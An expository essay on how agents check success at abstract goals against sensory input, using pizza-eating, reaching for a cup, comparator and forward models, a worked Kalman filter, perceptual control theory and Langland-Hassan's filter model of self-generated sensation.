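# How success at an abstract goal is checked against what the senses report

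## Why can success at a goal not be read straight off the senses?

Goal monitoring is the process by which an agent finds out whether it has achieved its goal. Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers usually describe it as a comparison between a representation of the desired outcome and a representation of the current situation. For a few goals, that description is nearly complete. A cook who wants 200 grams of flour, for example, pours until the scale shows 200. Most everyday goals are harder to check because the representation of the outcome is general, while the senses only report a particular scene.

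Eating a slice of pizza is one of the harder ones. All four of these people manage it:

- A woman stands on a pavement at noon and eats a hot slice of margherita off a paper plate.
- Her flatmate eats last night's leftover slice, cold, straight from the box in a dark bedroom.
- A man in a loud restaurant works through a wedge of deep-dish with a knife and fork.
- Someone with a heavy cold eats a slice of marinara, which has no cheese on it, and tastes almost nothing.

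The light, noise, temperature, taste and hand movements all differ across the four meals. It is hard to name a sensory detail that they share and other meals lack.

An actor on a film set provides a near miss. He bites into a hot slice of margherita, chews with apparent pleasure, and spits the mouthful into a bucket when the camera stops. Until he spits, his experience is almost the same as that of the woman on the pavement, and far closer to hers than the flatmate's is. An agent that judged success by how much its experience resembled some known success would count the actor as having succeeded and the flatmate as having failed.

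Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) face a similar difficulty in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it must eat the cheese now or could claim it and eat later, whether it must finish the piece, and even whether legal ownership would count as obtaining the cheese. The general problem is how to tell a goal made up of a list of propositions from a goal with one more proposition on the list. Each extra proposition can shrink the set of situations that count as success, but the agent may behave the same way under either goal until it meets a situation that satisfies only the shorter list.

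Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. Their conclusion concerns an outside observer who tries to work out a goal from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Rejecting it doesn't remove the questions, because an agent that checks its own success must also settle them, at least in the cases it meets. It must decide, for example, whether half a slice counts.

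### Goals, satisfaction conditions and formats

A *goal* is a representation of an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. Similarly, the psychologist Bernhard Hommel, in *GOALIATH* (2021), starts from an earlier review's definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states" and then asks how much of that idea a theory of action needs.

The *satisfaction condition* of a goal is what must be true of the world for the agent to have achieved it. The notion comes from the philosopher John Searle, and the lecture slides *Intentional architecture* summarise his wider scheme, in which mental states have a direction of fit. A belief or perception has to match the world, and if it doesn't, it is wrong. With a desire or intention, the world has to come to match the mental state, and until it does, there is still something to do.

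An *observation* is what the agent's senses or instruments deliver at a given time, and a *sensory expectation* is a representation of the observation that the agent is about to receive. For the woman on the pavement, the heat on her tongue is part of an observation, and the crunch she anticipates as her teeth reach the crust is part of a sensory expectation. The satisfaction condition is that she has eaten a slice of pizza, and no single observation can show this. Eating a slice takes several minutes, and the empty plate at the end would look the same if a dog had taken the last half. Even with perfect senses or instruments, she would need a memory of what happened.

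The four meals can count as equivalent relative to the goal, however different they feel. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) builds a formal theory on this idea, in which an agent's goal determines which of its possible experiences belong together. This grouping defines what a check has to get right, but it does not yet supply a mechanism for sorting a new experience into the correct group.

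How hard the sorting is depends partly on *format*, the way a representation carries its content. The sentence "the plate is empty" and a photograph of a bare plate can carry the same information, but the photograph also shows the plate's colour, the angle of the light and a crumb on the rim. Content and format can therefore vary separately. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) applies this distinction to goals, borrowing it from linguistics, where two sentences can differ in form and still describe the same event. In the paper's example, a person who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. The two goals mean nearly the same thing, but the second may be a better place to start planning, since the person can begin by thinking of a single dish. It is probably also easier to check, because cooking at home leaves evidence such as dirty pans, while not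 going to a restaurant leaves nothing to observe.

Abel and Ho also mention that classical planning, an older branch of AI, usually expresses a goal as a predicate, a condition that is true of some states of affairs and false of the rest. The predicate "has eaten a slice of pizza" covers all four meals without describing any of them, whereas a picture shows one meal in detail and so represents the other three poorly.

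Format matters to monitoring because it determines what a *comparator* can do. A comparator is a mechanism that takes two representations and signals whether, or how far, they differ. If both are photographs from the same camera in the same position, it can subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel. This is *same-format comparison*, in which both representations use the same variables and the same code, so the difference can be computed directly. If one is a photograph and the other a sentence, another process must first work out what the picture shows, or what the scene would look like if the sentence were true.

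### Thermostats and test loops

A thermostat performs the simplest goal check in common use. It stores a target temperature, such as 20 °C, and subtracts the sensor's reading from it. If the reading is 18 °C, the room is two degrees too cold and the thermostat turns the heating on. It turns the heating off once the reading reaches the target.

Comparing a thermostat's reading with its goal works only if the goal is a value on the sensor's scale, the sign of the difference indicates what to do next, and the reading tracks what the owner cares about. If the goal is 20, a lamp next to the sensor can produce a reading of 20 in a cold room. The observation then indicates success even though the satisfaction condition is unmet.

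Many different situations can satisfy a thermostat's goal. Sunshine, a radiator or a crowd of people can bring a room to 20 degrees, and the sensor gives the same reading each time, however much the rooms differ in other ways. The pizza case is hard because nobody has a sensor that gives one reading for every eaten slice of pizza and a different reading for everything else, not because many situations satisfy the goal.

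In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a more general unit, the test-operate-test-exit loop, or TOTE. Their well-known example is hammering a nail. The person tests whether the head is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, the person operates by hitting it with the hammer, then tests again. Once the head is flush, the person exits the loop. Hommel credits this work with making goals a topic in psychology again, after a long period in which stimulus-response theories had displaced them.

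TOTE requires much less of a goal than a thermostat does. It needs only a test that passes or fails and an action that might change the result. The goal needn't be a number, and the agent needn't know how far it is from reaching it. For example, an agent eating a slice of pizza tests whether the slice is eaten, takes another bite if it isn't, and repeats until the test passes.

It fits so easily because the loop doesn't specify how the test works, which is the difficult part of the actor and flatmate examples. Hommel has a similar complaint about later models of action, many of which reduce goals to unexplained instructions or to switches that somehow "know" when to operate. A diagram of that kind may be right as far as it goes, but it doesn't capture the difference between a nail and a slice of pizza, which is what matters here.

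### What the agent predicted and what it wanted

Later theorists did put something in the box. In the comparator models that grew out of this tradition, as Hommel describes them, a goal sets off a motor command and also a representation of the feedback that the command should produce. The feedback arrives, the comparator matches it against that representation, and the result is supposed to settle whether the agent reached its goal. (In most versions the expectation comes from a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the sensory result of a motor command from a copy of that command.)

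This answer confuses two questions an agent can ask about the same observation, whether it is what the agent predicted and whether it is what the agent wanted. A mismatch with the prediction is a *prediction error*, and a mismatch with what the agent wanted is a *goal error*.

It is easy to find published work that treats the predicted state and the desired state as the same thing. *Hearing a Voice as one's own* (Langland-Hassan, 2015) reports two purposes that researchers assign to prediction and comparison. They let an organism tell whether its own movement caused a sensory change, and whether it carried out the action it desired. For the second purpose, the paper describes the organism as comparing its final state with "the predicted/desired state". *Fractured Phenomenologies* (Langland-Hassan, 2008) also blends the two in its summary of research on limb movements, where the comparator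 matches the prediction with the achieved state to determine whether the desired movement took place.

For arm movements, treating the predicted result and the wanted result as the same thing does little harm. Someone reaching for a cup picks a motor command because they predict it will produce the result they want, so if their hand lands where they predicted, it has also landed where they wanted.

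A person can fail at the goal of eating pizza while correctly predicting what he will observe, and can achieve it despite a large prediction error. Suppose a hungry man picks up a pizza box that feels suspiciously light. He expects to see bare cardboard when he lifts the lid, and he does, so his prediction is correct but he has not eaten any pizza. Later he bites into a slice that he thinks is mushroom and finds that it is anchovy. The prediction error is large, but if he finishes the slice he has achieved his goal. A comparator that only matched observations against predictions would count the empty box as a success and the anchovy slice as a failure.

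Searle's directions of fit explain why it is a mistake to confuse a wrong prediction with an unmet goal. A man who is surprised to find anchovies on his pizza should correct his expectation. If he finds the box empty, he should keep his goal and find another pizza. If he treated his goal as a prediction, he would drop it as soon as he saw that it didn't match the facts.

Hommel gives a further reason to distinguish achieving a goal from predicting an outcome correctly. Even an action that a stimulus triggers automatically could involve predicting its outcome and testing that prediction, so prediction errors can occur in a system without goals. He is persuaded that people do have goals because they behave differently in the same surroundings. If a hungry person and a full one are offered the same food, only the hungry one is likely to eat it, although both could predict its taste equally well.

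His theory also suggests when meeting a goal can differ from getting the expected feedback. He contrasts the goal of grasping a cup quickly and with little effort with the goal of simply grasping *something*. In his example, the agent has three stored actions, which are grasping with the right hand, the left hand and the right foot. The right hand is clearly the best fit for the specific goal. All three fit the general goal equally well, so the agent chooses at random. Each action has its own expected feedback, so what the agent expects depends on which action it picked. If it reaches for a cup with the right hand and closes its fingers on a spoon, the feedback is wrong for that action, but the agent has still grasped something. A failed prediction is therefore less informative about whether the agent met its goal when the goal is more general.

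A comparator's zero error signal does not by itself show that one got what one wanted. Langland-Hassan quotes a related objection by Wu and Cho, two critics of comparator theories of hallucination, who point out that a zero error signal is not the same as a signal that one produced the sound oneself. A zero means that two representations matched, and its significance depends entirely on which two they were.

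### Four steps of monitoring

Psychologists who study goals that take days or months, such as losing weight, divide the check into more steps than TOTE does. In *The neural basis of monitoring goal progress*, Benn, Webb and colleagues (2014) draw four processes from earlier reviews. A person who wants to lose weight has to *attend* to relevant information every so often, for instance by stepping on the scales. They *update* the current state in working memory, replacing last week's weight with today's, and *compare* the new figure with the target. If the figure is higher than it should be, they may *detect a discrepancy*.

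Benn and colleagues argue that comparing is a separate step from detecting a discrepancy. When a diet is going to plan, the dieter still compares but finds nothing wrong. Much laboratory work has contrasted errors with correct responses, which can hide whatever people do in both cases. This matters for success because success is the case in which the comparison finds no remaining gap. An agent that noticed only errors could not tell whether it had compared and found a match or had never compared at all.

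On this account, monitoring does not include choosing what to do about a discrepancy, because a check may call for no action. Benn and colleagues follow the control theory of the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, in which monitoring is a feedback loop rather than a set of steps run once in a fixed order. The discrepancy guides further effort, the effort changes the current state, and the person checks again. A dieter, for example, steps on a bathroom scale, adjusts what they eat, and later weighs themselves again.

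The third step is similar too. The dieter compares kilograms with kilograms, say 82 on the scale against a target of 75, and gets a difference of seven. Now apply the same four steps to the pizza. The person attends to the plate and to the taste in their mouth, and updates their estimate to about half eaten. Then they have to compare this with the goal, which is neither a taste nor a view of a plate. They could try to turn the goal into a picture of what success would look like, or turn the tastes and glimpses into a judgement such as "that was pizza, and I ate a whole slice". Either way, most of the processing happens before the comparator receives two things in the same format.

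## How does comparison in a single format work?

Picking up a cup takes dozens of muscles, but it is much easier to check than eating a slice of pizza because the goal and what the eyes and joints report can both be positions of the hand. The difference between the two positions is a distance. Movement researchers have worked out in detail how a nervous system could use that distance, and they call the result the comparator model of motor control.

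### From the goal to the feedback

Suppose a woman at her desk wants a cup of coffee whose handle is 15 centimetres to the right of her hand. Swiney and Sousa (2014), in *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*, give a clear account of the steps, and for her reach they go roughly like this:

1. Her goal gives her a desired state, in which her hand is at the handle.
2. Her nervous system estimates where the hand is now. It has no direct access to the arm's actual position, as Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, point out, so it infers the position from recent commands, predictions and sensory feedback.
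3. An inverse model works out a motor command that should take the hand from the estimated position to the desired one.
4. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it, the *efference copy*, goes to a forward model.
5. From the copy, the forward model produces a sensory expectation, for example of how the bend in her elbow will feel and where she will see her hand.
6. The arm moves, and her eyes, skin, muscles and tendons deliver the actual feedback.

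Some researchers use "corollary discharge" for the copy of the command and others use it for the prediction, as Langland-Hassan notes, so it is safer to check which one an author means.

The inverse model turns wanted positions into commands, reversing what the body does when it turns commands into positions. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, observes that a good controller and a body in series return the goal, so a target of 15 centimetres produces a hand at 15 centimetres. Comparison is needed because this doesn't always happen. Arms get tired, sleeves catch on desks, and people misjudge distances.

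### Three comparisons

By the end of the reach there are three descriptions of the hand's position: where she wants it, where the forward model predicts it will be, and where her senses report it to be. Comparing each pair serves a different purpose.

Comparing the desired state with the predicted state lets her catch a bad command. If the forward model predicts that the command will carry her hand to 19 centimetres, she is about to knock the cup over. She can change the command before it reaches the muscles, or adjust it during the movement, without waiting for sensory feedback.

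This comparison can happen even when nobody moves. *A theoretical perspective on action consequences in action imagery* (Rieger, Boe and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on imagined actions, which produce no actual feedback, so only the wanted and predicted results can be compared. People who imagined throwing darts reported that the darts landed in different places, and not always on target. Their imagined throws were more accurate than their real ones, but people whose real throws were scattered or drifted to one side tended to show the same pattern in their imagined throws. Typists who only imagined typing noticed about as many planning errors as in real typing, but fewer errors in the commands to their fingers. A check against predictions can therefore catch some failures in advance, though it probably misses many that arise in carrying out the movement.

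The desired state is compared with the actual state at the start of the reach and again after the movement has begun. Swiney and Sousa describe the comparison at the start, which gives the inverse model the distance to cover. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a 2017 review, describes the later one, when feedback allows a new estimate of the actual state and any remaining difference can correct the command. Strictly, the comparison uses this estimate because the actual state can't be known directly. Of the three comparisons, only the one between the desired and actual states can show whether the woman has reached the cup.

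Two patients show how much this comparison depends on the senses. *The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) describes I.W. and G.L., who lost their sense of touch and of where their limbs are after viral infections. They can still send commands to their muscles, but to move accurately they have to watch their movements, using vision in place of the lost position sense. I.W.'s gestures in conversation still look normal when he can't see his hands, perhaps because a gesture doesn't have to reach an exact target.

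Comparing the predicted state with the actual state leaves the goal out altogether. A difference could mean that the forward model was wrong, that something pushed the arm, or that the senses were noisy. The nervous system can use it to correct its estimate of where the arm is and to retrain the forward model. (Researchers also use this comparison to explain why people feel that their movements are their own.)

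Retraining the forward model matters because bodies change. Limbs grow, muscles weaken, and a command that once moved the hand 15 centimetres may later move it 13. Grush uses retraining to explain a pattern in people who still feel an amputated limb. Those whose limb was paralysed before the amputation often can't move the phantom, while those whose limb wasn't paralysed often can. On his explanation, feedback from the paralysed limb showed no movement whatever the command, so the forward model learned to predict no movement. The pattern has exceptions, and Grush's source for it is a personal communication, so it is suggestive at best.

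Blakemore and colleagues add that patients who can move their phantom limbs at first often lose the ability. They explain that the limb doesn't move, so the prediction is wrong and the forward model adapts. Grush, however, distinguishes a lack of information from information that nothing happened, and says that only the latter contradicts the prediction. If he is right, a missing limb shouldn't cause the forward model to adapt, and the later loss needs another explanation. The two accounts disagree about whether a missing signal counts as an observation, and a monitoring system needs a rule for this before it can compare anything.

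### Why predict the feedback at all?

A simpler design would skip the forward model and work like the thermostat, moving the hand until its distance from the cup reached zero.

The usual objection is that feedback arrives too late. Langland-Hassan, citing work on forward models from the 1990s, reports that people correct their arm movements during grasping within 200 to 300 milliseconds, too quickly to be relying on what they see or feel. Suppose a hand moves at 60 centimetres per second towards a cup 15 centimetres away. It reaches the cup in 250 milliseconds. If feedback took that long, the signal that the hand was at its starting position would arrive as the fingers touched the handle, and a controller relying on that signal would keep pushing.

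*Is the cerebellum a Smith predictor?* (Miall, Weir and colleagues, 1993) proposes that the motor system uses predictive models to control movement better than negative feedback could. *Internal models in the cerebellum* (Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, 1998) also presents forward models as a way to overcome the delay in sensory feedback. The Smith predictor is an engineering design for controlling processes that respond slowly. It acts on a fast prediction and stores a copy, which it compares with feedback about the same moment when that feedback arrives. Without the wait, it would compare a prediction about now with feedback about what happened a quarter of a second ago, and even a perfect prediction would look wrong.

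Fast corrections don't prove that the brain contains a forward model. A system could learn to send corrective commands early, in response to certain patterns in delayed feedback, without ever predicting a sensation.

Grush's main example is an experiment that Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan published in 1995. People moved a hand they couldn't see for half a second or longer, then estimated where it was. They overestimated how far it had moved, and the error grew with the length of the movement up to about one second, then shrank. This happened whether a force helped the hand, resisted it or did neither. The experimenters argued that a mixture of prediction and sensory feedback would produce this rise and fall, but that neither would alone. With a mixture, people have only the prediction early in a movement, so its errors build up until the feedback starts to correct it.

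This is decent evidence that people combine predictions with feedback when they judge where a hand is. It doesn't directly concern whether they judge that they have reached a target, although they need to judge where the hand is to do that. The 2025 review *Embodied sensorimotor control* still presents internal models in the brain as a hypothesis.

### Why must the prediction have the same form as the feedback?

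Advocates of forward models explicitly require a shared format. In a passage that Langland-Hassan quotes, Miall and colleagues write that internal models have to predict the outcome "in a form suitable to compare with the actual outcome", and they infer that the models work in visual or egocentric coordinates (positions relative to the person's own body). Grush calls a forward model an *emulator* and defines its output as "identical or similar to the feedback signal" that the body produces.

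Grush explains why the brain can't compare the copy of the command directly with the feedback. A motor plan is a sequence of muscle tensions or joint angles. The feedback comes from stretch receptors in the muscles and sensors in the tendons, and there is no reason to expect it to contain even the same number of variables as the plan. Only the body or an emulator can convert one into the other. The body produces real sensations when it moves, and an emulator produces mock ones. Grush compares the emulator to a flight simulator, which turns a pilot's hand and foot movements into instrument readings without an aircraft.

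The emulator could do this by looking up the closest match in a large table of past commands and the feedback that followed them. It could also be what Grush calls an articulated model, with a part for each important variable of the body, such as the angle of the elbow, and connections that make the parts affect each other as the real variables do. The comparator works the same way with either, as long as the emulator's output is in the same format as the feedback.

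Carruthers describes comparing two representing vehicles (the physical signals that carry the content) to determine whether they represent the same movement. This is reliable only if both signals use the same code. For example, two thermometers in the same room might show 20 °C and 68 °F. Subtracting the numbers gives 48, although both readings represent the same temperature. If thermometers in two different rooms showed 20 °C and 20 °F, the difference would be zero, although the second room would be much colder.

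Rieger and colleagues extend the requirement to the goal. In their view, intended, predicted and actual effects all have a perceptual format. A basketball player who wants to score would then represent the goal partly as the sight of the ball going through the net. This allows any two of the three effects to be compared without conversion, but only for goals that have a characteristic look, sound or feel.

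### Perceptual control theory

The control theorist William Powers took this idea further in work that began in the 1950s. In his *perceptual control theory*, a goal is a reference value, the value a perceived variable should have, and people vary their actions to bring the perception to that value. Cruise control, for example, holds a car's speed without sensing the hill or headwind that slowed the car.

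A standard task in this research is to keep a cursor level with a target that moves up and down a screen. The model needs only three quantities:

- The perception *p* is the height of the cursor minus the height of the target.
- The reference *r* is the value of *p* that the person wants.
- The error *e* is *r* − *p*, and the cursor moves at a speed proportional to it.

Someone who wants the cursor on the target has a reference of 0. If the cursor is 3 centimetres too low, *p* is −3 and the error is 3, so the person moves the cursor up. If the experimenter instead asks for the cursor to stay 2 centimetres above the target, the reference becomes 2 and the error becomes 5, but nothing else in the model changes. The model uses only a goal error, with no forward model or prediction error.

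In simulations, a version of this model with a perceptual delay reproduced a participant's cursor movements to within about 4 percent of their range. So a delay alone doesn't make prediction necessary. But tracking lasts long enough for late feedback to be useful, so the result is weaker evidence about a quick reach that is nearly over when the first feedback arrives.

Perceptual control theory also bears on the claim by Rajcic and Søgaard that an observer can't objectively measure a system's goal. Powers's followers test for a goal by gently disturbing a variable that they suspect the person is controlling, such as the height of the cursor. If the person's actions cancel the disturbance, the variable is probably the controlled one, and the value the person keeps it at is the reference. The test works well on a screen, where the experimenter can disturb one thing at a time. But the experimenter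 still has to guess which variables to try, and the test can't distinguish between two variables that always change together. For the mouse and the cheese, the experimenter would have to find a way to vary legal ownership without varying anything else.

### A Kalman filter worked by hand

The woman at the desk has a prediction and some feedback, and neither is fully reliable. She needs a single estimate of her hand's position before she can compare it with the goal. Grush proposes that the brain uses something like a *Kalman filter*, which estimates a hidden state by repeatedly predicting an observation and using the error to correct its estimate.

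In one dimension the arithmetic is short. Suppose that partway through the reach, the forward model predicts that her hand has moved 10 centimetres, with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so the prediction is typically off by about 2 centimetres. Her eyes put the hand at 12 centimetres, with a variance of 1. The filter then makes four calculations:

- Prediction error = measurement − prediction = 12 − 10 = 2
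- Gain = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance) = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8
- New estimate = prediction + gain × prediction error = 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6
- New variance = (1 − gain) × prediction variance = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

The gain is the share of the prediction error that the filter uses to correct its estimate. Here the eyes are the more reliable source, so the estimate moves most of the way towards 12. The new variance is lower than either of the old ones because the new estimate combines information from both sources. In a dim room, the measurement might have a variance of 16. The gain would then be 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, and the same reading would move the estimate only to 10.4.

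The goal enters only after these calculations. The handle is at 15 centimetres, so the goal error is 15 − 11.6 = 3.4 centimetres, which is how far her hand still has to move. If the handle had been at 11.6, the goal error would be zero, although the prediction error would still be 2, as in the anchovy slice example. If she had seen her hand at 10, exactly as predicted, the prediction error would be zero, but her hand would still be 5 centimetres short of the handle, as in the empty pizza box example.

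The handle is at 15, so she sends a command to move 3.4 centimetres, and the filter runs again with a new prediction of 15. Movement adds uncertainty, so the prediction's variance rises, say by 1.2 to 2. Her eyes report 14.4, again with a variance of 1. The prediction error is −0.6 and the gain is 2 ÷ 3, so the estimate is 14.6 and the goal error is 0.4. The filter uses the prediction error to estimate where the hand is, and she uses the goal error to decide whether to keep moving.

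When the gain is at its maximum of 1, the estimate always equals the measurement, and the system works as ordinary feedback control. The estimate comes from predictions alone, without input from the senses, when the gain is at its minimum of 0. Grush thinks people imagine movements by running the system at this minimum with the muscles switched off.

The cup example is a convenient special case because the measurement and the estimate are both in centimetres along the same line. Grush also describes a ship's crew, whose estimate is a position on a map and whose observations are bearings, the angles to landmarks or stars. The crew can't subtract an angle from a position. On the filter's scheme, they would use the predicted position to work out which bearing they should see, compare it with the bearing they do see, and convert the difference into a shift on the map. If they are heading for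 a harbour, they can then compare the corrected position with the harbour's position.

The crew uses two formats, but each comparison uses only one, because bearings are compared with bearings and positions with positions. This works because geometry gives the crew a reliable way to convert one format into the other. An agent can therefore construct a shared format for a comparison, and the hard part may be the conversion. No comparable formula converts between "has eaten a slice of pizza" and a taste of tomato.

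Real crews don't calculate optimal gains, and Grush says they are often good but seldom optimal. He claims that brains and crews share the general procedure of predicting, comparing and correcting. The worked numbers illustrate that procedure and aren't measurements of what neurons do.

### What does the method need?

Both sides of the comparison need the variables being compared, but they don't have to share every variable that the senses report. Langland-Hassan mentions that a prediction could be coarser than the input and specify values for only some of the input's parts. A goal could do the same. The woman's target can specify only the position of her hand, and the comparison can leave out the colour of her sleeve.

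The method also needs a measure of distance. With one variable, subtraction is enough, but with several, each needs a weight. If someone reaching for a handle stops 1 centimetre short with her fingers 1 centimetre too far apart, the two errors may not matter equally. The variances in a Kalman filter determine how much it relies on each source of information, but not how much it matters that she missed the handle.

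Finally, the target has to be a point or a range on those variables. If any position from 14 to 16 centimetres will do, the goal error is the distance from the estimate to the nearer edge, or zero if the estimate is inside the range. An estimate of 11.6 gives an error of 2.4. Even when the error is zero, the hand may be outside the range, because the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the estimate is exactly 15 and its errors follow a normal distribution. With a variance of 0.8, there is about a 74 percent chance that the hand is in the range. With a variance of 4, which was the variance of the forward model's estimate before she looked, the chance is about 38 percent.

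Reaching for a cup meets all three conditions. The woman sees both the handle and her hand, so she can represent them as positions in the same space. She also senses her hand's position through her joints, and years of practice have taught her to relate that sense to what she sees. The distance between hand and handle is an ordinary physical distance that shrinks as she reaches. The target is a region around the handle, small enough that "near the middle of it" is a useful instruction. Her arm also behaves much the same from one reach to the next, so the forward model has many similar reaches to learn from.

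Even here, some choices have to be made before the comparator starts. Blakemore and colleagues describe the goal as grasping and lifting the cup without breaking it or letting it slip, and many different movements would satisfy that. She could use her left hand, or take the cup by the rim. Once she has settled on her right hand and the handle, the goal has become a position, and the comparator can find the error by subtraction. If the cup turns out to be her colleague's, the goal error will still fall to zero when her hand arrives, because the target doesn't include whose cup it is.

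## Can an expectation do its work without any comparison?

Every comparison in the reach for the cup needed an expectation in the same format as the feedback. In 2008 Langland-Hassan argued that some of what psychologists explain by such comparisons could happen without them, and he refined the argument in 2015. On his *filter model*, a command to move weakens or deletes the input that the movement usually causes, without any comparison between that input and a prediction.

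Langland-Hassan's filter is a sensory filter, which acts directly on the input and needs no prediction in the input's format. It differs from the Kalman filter, a Bayesian filter that compares predictions with observations in a shared format. From here on, "filter" on its own means a sensory filter.

### Did the eye move, or the room?

The idea grew out of an old problem about vision. When someone looks to the right, the image of the room slides left across the retina. It would slide the same way if the eye stayed still and the room moved left, so the retinal signal alone doesn't show which one moved. *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis* traces the usual answer to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who suggested that the nervous system uses information about the motor command to predict the change the eye movement should cause.

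Langland-Hassan describes a demonstration in which you close one eye and press lightly on the side of the other eyelid. The room seems to wobble, but it appears still when you turn your head so that the image shifts by a similar amount. Around 1950, Roger Sperry and, separately, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt explained the difference. A normal command to move the eyes comes with a signal that prepares the visual system for the shift. Pressing on the eyelid shifts the image without this signal, so nothing corrects for the shift.

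Experimenters partly paralysed a man's eye muscles with the drug curare and asked him to look to one side. His eyes stayed still and the image on his retina didn't change, but the room seemed to move in the direction he had tried to look.

Sperry wrote only of "anticipatory adjustments" for the direction and speed of each eye movement. Von Holst imagined a positive signal that cancels a negative sensory signal, as 4 cancels −4. Langland-Hassan points out that neither wrote about comparing two states. Forward models with comparators came decades later, from research on limbs, and he thinks psychologists then confused these models with the earlier ideas.

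### A retina with nine cells

To separate them, he imagines a retina with only nine cells, in three rows and three columns. Each cell is either ON or OFF. The person is looking at a vertical line, which turns the middle column ON and leaves the rest OFF. When she looks to the right, the line should move to the left column.

In the comparator model, the visual system uses the current grid and a copy of the command to predict the next grid, in which the left column is ON. When the new input arrives, a comparator compares it with the predicted grid. The two agree, so the system cancels the input, and later stages of vision never receive it.

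The filter model starts from the same grid and the same command but produces an instruction to turn OFF the three cells in the left column. It comes from a rule for looking right: turn OFF each cell to the left of any cell that is ON now. When the new input arrives, the instruction takes effect and the grid goes blank. The system never produces a picture of a line in the left column. Langland-Hassan compares this to editing a film in which certain useless frames always follow an all-red frame. An editor could make a fixed sequence of cuts after every red frame without comparing the cuts with anything.

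He thinks the filter model has two advantages. It needs only one rule, whereas the comparator model needs one rule to produce a prediction and another to change the input in light of it. And since a delete command needn't resemble a visual image, researchers studying why cancellation fails in some people shouldn't assume that the fault lies in the brain areas that produce imagery.

Langland-Hassan says that the filter model mathematically achieves the same cancellation as the comparator model. That is true when the input is as expected, but not when part of the expected input fails to arrive. Suppose someone rubs out the middle of the line while the woman's eye is moving, so that the middle cell of the left column stays OFF. The table shows what each mechanism does in this case and three others. For von Holst's subtraction, an expected cell counts as +1 and an incoming one as −1.

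| What arrives after the command to look right | Comparator | Delete command | Von Holst's subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left column, as expected | No error | Blank grid | Zero everywhere |
| The left column with its middle cell OFF | Error at that cell | Blank grid | +1 at that cell |
| The left column plus one ON cell on the right | Error at the extra cell | The extra cell stays ON | −1 at the extra cell |
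| The middle column, because the eye never moved | Errors at six cells | The middle column stays ON | +1 at three left cells, −1 at three middle cells |

When the middle of the line is missing, the delete command switches OFF a cell that is already OFF, leaving the same blank grid as when the whole line arrives. But the comparator signals an error, and the subtraction leaves a remainder in the right place.

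Deletion handles an extra cell much better, because the cell passes through. With the paralysed eye, the delete command doesn't remove the middle column, and a line that stays at the same place on the retina while the eye turns right would have to be moving right itself. That fits what the man with the paralysed eye muscles reported, so his case doesn't count against the filter model.

Deletion can therefore reveal something extra, but not the absence of something expected or a substitution in the same place. If each cell had a brightness from 0 to 9, and a cell expected to be 7 was 4, deletion would set it to 0, just as it would a 7. Subtraction would leave a difference of 3.

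The missing cell suggests that von Holst's scheme involves a comparison, although Langland-Hassan counts him among those who managed without one. The scheme leaves a remainder that shows which cell differs and in which direction, and the arithmetic works only if the expectation and the input use the same cells and scale. By this report's definitions, that is a same-format comparison, whether or not von Holst called it one.

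Langland-Hassan expects defenders of comparator models to reply that filtering is also a sort of comparison. He finds that an odd use of the word but doesn't think it matters much. It seems to matter more than he allows, because a filter and a comparator give different outputs for the same input.

A filter that weakened expected signals without removing them would lose less. Many researchers call this weakening "attenuation", as does *The comparator account on thought insertion, alien voices and inner speech* (Vicente, 2014). If the filter multiplied each expected cell by 0.2 and the middle of the line were missing, the left column would be 0.2, 0, 0.2, and the gap would remain. But a later process could treat the 0 as a failure only if it had the information that 0.2 was expected there, and checking for the 0.2 would be a comparison.

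### Why a missing signal matters for success

Checking success often means checking that an expected sensation occurred. A man locking his front door turns the key and expects a click. If a filter removed the click, he would hear silence whether or not the bolt had moved. A comparator would signal an error if the click didn't come, and he would try the key again.

The filter would still help him notice things he hadn't caused. With less noise from his own keys, for example, he might hear a neighbour say hello. But it wouldn't help him find out whether the door was locked.

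An agent that relied on a deleting filter's output would be even worse off than one that noticed only errors, because it couldn't tell a match from one kind of error.

None of this refutes Langland-Hassan, because he offers the filter to explain how the nervous system quietens input that it caused itself, not how it checks goals. An expectation can quieten that input without a comparison, at least in principle. He accepts that fast corrections in grasping seem to need some kind of predictive mechanism, and his 2015 paper proposes filtering in addition to whatever comparisons people use to monitor their speech.

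### What do the experiments show?

Most people can't tickle themselves. The somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, responds much less to a person's own touch than to a touch from outside. When Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues asked people with schizophrenia to rate both kinds of touch, the participants rated their own touch as just as intense as someone else's. Langland-Hassan takes this as a sign that the usual weakening had failed.

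A comparator can explain why it is normally so hard to tickle yourself. The hand moves as commanded, the touch matches the prediction, and the match weakens the sensation. But a filter can explain it too, if the command to move the hand also weakens the sensation of the touch that usually follows.

Experiments on speech look more promising, because researchers can alter what speakers hear while they talk. The auditory cortex responds less to a person's voice while she is speaking than when she listens to a recording of it. *Speech target modulates speaking induced suppression in auditory cortex* summarises several studies that measured this difference with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active brain cells. The studies examined the large response about 100 milliseconds after a sound begins.

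In 2006 Theda Heinks-Maldonado, Srikantan Nagarajan and John Houde had people speak while hearing their own voice through headphones, sometimes unaltered and sometimes with the pitch shifted. Brain areas that process speech responded less to the unaltered voice. The researchers proposed that a precise forward model predicts the sound, and that suppression of this response is greatest for the sounds closest to the prediction. *Error-dependent modulation of speech-induced auditory suppression for pitch-shifted voice feedback* reports a similar result from 22 speakers of American English. Suppression was strongest for the unaltered voice and shrank or disappeared when the voice differed from what the speaker should have heard.

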